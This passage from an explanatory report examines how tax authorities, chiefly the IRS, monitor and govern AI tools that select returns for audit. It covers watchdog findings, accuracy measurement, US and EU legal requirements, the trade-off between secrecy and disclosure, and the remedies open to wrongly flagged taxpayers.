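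Nobody knows whether the models are better or worse than the old methods, and the poor early results for large partnerships suggest that it would be unwise to assume they are better. The IRS agreed to draw up a measurement plan, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance. TIGTA has since listed all three of its recommendations as open.

The IRS also lacks a reliable list of its AI uses. Its inventory grew from 10 uses in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, but GAO found that this was partly because the IRS had begun 43 of them before August 2022 and didn't record them until 2023 or later. More than a quarter of the entries lacked information on how the tool was supposed to benefit the agency, which makes it hard to judge later whether the tool succeeded. No single body managed AI investments across the agency.

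The research unit had meanwhile lost 63 employees who worked full-time or part-time on AI. Heckman (2026), in *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities*, reports TIGTA's view that the agency's total headcount is in line with past levels, but that the cuts came quickly and drove out many experienced people. Losing experienced staff is a particular problem for monitoring, because comparing the new method with the old one requires someone who remembers how the old one worked.

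TIGTA returned to the subject in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*, which Targeted News Service lists as issued on 24 September 2026. According to Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, the IRS now has hundreds of uses for AI and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them. Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, reports that only one of five use cases had any documents describing how staff had tested the data. IRS managers said that staff had done the checks but had not made it a priority to write them down.

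Five cases are too few to estimate an agency-wide rate, and they may not include an audit tool. Still, an undocumented check is of little use to a successor who has to repeat it after the analyst leaves.

Other countries have similar gaps. In 2025 the Australian National Audit Office judged the Australian Taxation Office's AI governance only partly effective, and found that about three quarters of the 43 AI models in use had no completed data ethics assessment. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms, and six failed its basic requirements. Two years later it counted 433 AI systems across the central government, only 5% of which appeared in the public register of algorithms. Organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems it asked about.

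### What a monitoring plan should record

Most of these findings concern missing documents, and an administration could fill in every form without learning how often its flags are wrong. To measure that, it needs audit results. Suppose it audits 1,000 flagged returns and has the same inspectors audit another 200 drawn at random from all returns filed. A change to a return counts as "upheld" if no appeal or court later overturns it.

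| Risk score | Audits | Returns changed | Overturned later | Upheld changes per 100 audits | Hours per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 300 | 210 | 15 | 65 | 20 |
| 80–89 | 400 | 200 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| 70–79 | 300 | 90 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Random audits | 200 | 40 | 4 | 18 | 20 |

Overall, half of the flagged returns needed a change, but precision by *score band* was high at the top of the tool's range and low at the bottom. The administration needs this breakdown when it gains or loses inspectors, because it then moves the cut-off and has to know how accurate the flags near it are.

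Inspectors did almost as well in the random audits as in the lowest band, where the success rate was 20%, and with samples of this size the difference could easily be chance. Without that comparison, 20% might look tolerable for difficult cases. Random audits also supply the base rate and find kinds of evasion that the tool never flags.

TIGTA wanted to know whether a new model beats the old method. To find out, the administration could randomly assign each place in the year's audit plan to one of the two methods. It should not tell inspectors which method chose a case, because they may work harder on cases from the method they trust, as inspectors in Senegal may have done.

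Hours per case show how much time the weak flags take. The lowest band takes 9,000 of the 25,000 hours spent on flagged returns, or 36%, and produces 60 of the 415 upheld changes, or 14%. Those hours might still be justified if the few evaders in the band owe very large sums, so the plan also has to record the tax collected. The French administration can't do this calculation because it keeps no separate record of hours for its data-mining cases.

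Overturned assessments show where inspectors were wrong. In the lowest band, inspectors changed 30% of the returns, but a third of those changes were later overturned. Without this column, the administration would count 30 compliant taxpayers as successes and might train the next model on them. The figures arrive late, since an IRS appeal takes nearly a year on average, and they cover only people who contest their assessments. An administration should therefore count default assessments separately. If 100 people never answer their letters and none of them appeals, the reversal rate is zero whether or not they owed anything.

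*Model drift* is a change over time in the relationship between a model's input data and its predictions, which can make the model less accurate. TIGTA cites GAO guidance that an agency should decide in advance how much drift it will accept. The new deduction for overtime pay is an obvious source of drift. An analyst can spot the first signs within weeks, for instance if the share of returns above the cut-off rises from 5% to 9%. Audits then have to establish whether evasion has risen or the model has gone wrong.

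Detecting drift takes a fair number of audits. If precision in the top band fell from 65% to 50% over 300 audits, the margin of error on the new figure would be about six percentage points, and the fall would almost certainly be real. With only 30 audits, the margin would be about 18 points, and the fall might be due to chance. An administration that has lost inspectors completes fewer audits, so it is slower to notice when its model is directing the remaining inspectors to the wrong cases.

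TIGTA also suggested that the IRS compare the three issues its classification model recommends for each return with those the inspector pursued. The IRS could then stop recommending issues that never lead to a change and add productive ones that inspectors found themselves. The data already exist, because inspectors list every adjustment when they close a case. Dropping unproductive issues needs some care, though, because hidden cash income is hard to prove and may therefore look unproductive. If the model stopped recommending it, such income would be easier to hide.

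### What federal guidance requires

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2025) replaced earlier guidance with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, a memorandum that tells American agencies both to adopt AI faster and to put safeguards on "high-impact" uses. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights, access to services or certain other interests. In a new section of its manual, the IRS (2026) presumes that this definition covers any AI that influences whether a taxpayer faces an audit or which parts of a return inspectors examine.

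For such tools, project teams have to do seven things:

- test the tool before using it
- write an impact assessment
- monitor the tool's performance and possible harms
- train the staff who use it
- provide human oversight
- offer consistent remedies or appeals
- consult users and the public

The impact assessment must state the expected benefit and discuss the quality of the data. If a tool performs badly, the responsible official must plan to stop using it until the problems are fixed. If the agency can't reduce the risks properly, it must shut the tool down.

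These requirements are good as written, and the one to monitor performance answers TIGTA's main criticism. But the IRS can apply the duty to stop a tool that performs badly only if someone has defined "badly". If it doesn't know how many fruitless audits the old method produced, it can hardly tell whether the new one has fallen below an acceptable level.

The definition of AI also excludes systems that run entirely on rules written by people. The Dependent Database's hand-written check against the child support registry would probably be excluded, even though it flagged the separated father. The machine learning model that then ranks the suspect returns would be covered. DIF is harder to classify. IRS managers say it isn't AI, but the manual covers supervised models and states that no system is too simple to qualify.

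An official can also decide that a tool isn't high-impact, perhaps by arguing that an employee's screening, not the score, is the principal basis for the audit. The official has to document the reasons, and others in the IRS can overrule the decision. A pilot can go ahead without some of the safeguards if a senior board certifies it. That exception matters because a taxpayer whom a pilot wrongly selects has to find the same receipts as anyone else who is audited.

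Treasury's chief AI officer can waive safeguards for tools in full use, but the department's *Compliance Plan* (2025) for the OMB memorandum states that Treasury doesn't expect to need waivers. Agencies have to publish any waivers they grant, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. Agencies had 365 days, until early April 2026, to document the safeguards. After TIGTA's September review, the IRS promised to complete impact assessments for the high-impact tools already in use as of November, seven months after that deadline.

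Taxpayers gain little directly from the memorandum. OMB states that it governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights for the public, so a taxpayer probably can't get an audit cancelled just because the IRS skipped an impact assessment.

### How European law treats tax authorities

Apart from its bans, the European Union's AI Act places its strictest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk, including some that law enforcement authorities use to assess people. Recital 59, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes AI that tax and customs authorities use specifically for administrative proceedings from that law enforcement category. No other high-risk category clearly covers the selection of ordinary audits, so most audit tools are not subject to these requirements.

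The exclusion doesn't cover everything a tax authority does. A tool for criminal investigations may still be high-risk, and a tool that evaluates whether people qualify for essential public benefits is high-risk whichever office runs it. A model like the one Toeslagen used for childcare benefits would therefore probably be high-risk, while a model that picks VAT returns for audit would not. This distinction roughly follows the harm a false positive can do, but a frozen tax refund can make a family miss its rent just as easily as a stopped benefit can.

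The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest in areas such as benefits.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to an audit tool that processes personal data, even if the tool isn't high-risk under the AI Act. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Administrations could once easily answer that the computer only produces a score and an official takes the decision.

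The Court of Justice weakened that answer in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 may still apply to a tax decision when the official responsible nearly always follows a risk score.

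It is uncertain how far the ruling applies to audits. Withholding a refund for months very likely affects a taxpayer "significantly", but a letter asking for two receipts may not. Even when the effect is significant, national law can authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards, and the GDPR's preamble gives monitoring tax evasion as an example. The ruling therefore doesn't ban risk scores, but it makes a nominal human check a poor legal defence.

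### Secrecy and disclosure

The argument for keeping selection rules secret is that cheats would use them to avoid audits. If everyone knew that the administration checks gifts to charity above 8% of income, a cheat would claim 7.9%. Honest people can't adjust their figures, because those figures are true, so the tool would flag fewer cheats and just as many honest donors, which would lower its precision. American law therefore lets the IRS withhold its standards for selecting returns if disclosure would seriously impair enforcement.

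That argument is strong for formulas, weights and cut-offs, but much weaker for error rates. A cheat who learns that 40% of a tool's flags are correct still doesn't know what to write on the return. A table of detection rates by trade would be an exception, because it would show evaders which trades are safest, but an administration could publish totals instead or wait a few years. Evaders would also find it hard to game the outside records a tool uses just by knowing about them. If the father knew that the IRS consults a child support registry, he could get a wrong entry corrected before he files.

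Administrations often withhold more than the formula. Of the 126 AI uses that GAO counted, 65 were either too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research. GAO (2026) published details of 57 others in a supplement. According to FedScoop, the Treasury's public inventory lists 61 uses at the IRS, up from 49 a year earlier. Outsiders can learn from these lists that a tool exists, but little about whether it works. TIGTA's account of the pilot for selecting individual returns also omitted the size of the results.

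A British case tested whether a tax authority may keep even the existence of a tool secret. In December 2023 Tom Elsbury, a tax adviser, asked HMRC about its use of AI in checking claims for research and development tax credits. HMRC first confirmed that it held relevant information but refused to release it. It then refused to confirm or deny that it held any, arguing that an answer could help people file false claims. The Information Commissioner, who oversees freedom of information, sided with HMRC.

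In August 2025 the First-tier Tribunal overruled both HMRC and the Information Commissioner. It found that the Commissioner had given too little weight to transparency, and that HMRC's refusal to answer fed suspicion that it was using AI and could discourage honest companies from claiming. The tribunal ordered HMRC to say whether it held the information. It did not find that HMRC had used AI in these checks, and HMRC could still argue that particular documents should stay secret.

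The tribunal was surely right about this request. Learning that HMRC has some unspecified AI tool helps a company that invents a research project very little, but it is more useful to a company with a real project, which can ask whether a person has read its evidence.

Too much secrecy can also lead a court to block an entire system. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch state from using SyRI, which combined government records to look for benefit and tax fraud, partly because the state had disclosed too little for anyone to check how the system worked.

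As a compromise, German law forbids publishing details of the tax administration's risk systems if this could endanger equal and lawful taxation, but it also sets requirements for their use. The administration must select enough cases at random, have officials check the cases the system selects, and regularly review whether the system meets its goals. Random selection is especially useful because taxpayers cannot arrange their returns to avoid it.

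### What a wrongly flagged taxpayer can do

The flag itself gives the taxpayer nothing to appeal. He usually doesn't know about it until a letter arrives or a refund fails to, and many flagged taxpayers never find out because nobody has time to check them. In the United States, his options then depend on how far the case has gone:

| Stage | What the taxpayer can do | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|
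| Audit letter | Send documents or ask for more time | 30 days |
| Proposed changes | Ask the Independent Office of Appeals to review them | 30 days |
| Notice of deficiency | Petition the Tax Court without paying first | 90 days |
| Tax assessed but unpaid | Send new evidence and ask the IRS to reconsider | No fixed limit |
| Refund claim denied | Sue for the refund | Two years |

A dispute is by far the easiest to resolve in its early stages. If the father has a school record with his son's address, sending it with his first reply may end the case. If he misses the IRS's first letter and the notice of deficiency, he can still ask the IRS to reconsider, but by then it may have started to collect the tax. A taxpayer who faces serious hardship, such as eviction while the IRS holds a refund, can ask the Taxpayer Advocate Service to step in at any stage.

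All these remedies let taxpayers dispute the tax they owe, but not the tool that selected them. Since *Greenberg's Express* (1974), the Tax Court has generally refused to examine why the IRS chose a taxpayer or how it prepared its case. The court decides what the taxpayer owes on the evidence before it. It makes narrow exceptions, including for selection based on race, but a taxpayer would struggle to prove such selection without seeing how the tool works. Proof that a model is wrong nine times out of ten wouldn't help a taxpayer who owes the money, and one who doesn't can win without it.

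That approach makes sense for deciding a single tax bill, but it means courts rarely examine a tool's error rate. A thousand wrongly flagged people could each win their case without anyone establishing that the same registry caused all the errors. This is another reason for an administration to record which flag led to each overturned assessment.

A taxpayer who wins a dispute with the IRS is not compensated for lost time, but can recover some legal costs if the IRS's position was not substantially justified. The law generally counts only costs incurred once the IRS formally proposes more tax. If the inspector accepts the taxpayer's papers before then, the taxpayer gets nothing for the lost workday or the accountant's bill. Most false positives that inspectors recognise promptly probably end this way.

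Data protection law also lets Europeans challenge the information behind a flag. They can ask what personal data an authority holds about them, have mistakes corrected and complain to a regulator. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a credit check, that people subject to an automated decision can demand an intelligible explanation of how their data led to the result. If the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court weighs the need for secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. National laws can restrict these rights to protect tax collection, so a taxpayer may well not get the full reasons for an audit during the audit itself.

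Correcting the data matters because the same error can cause another false flag. Suppose the father proves that his son lives with him, but the registry still places the boy with his mother. The same rule will flag the father's return again next year. Taxpayers can ask the IRS to drop an audit if it checked the same items in either of the previous two years and changed nothing. But the father can't ask until he gets another letter, and by then the IRS may have frozen his credit again.
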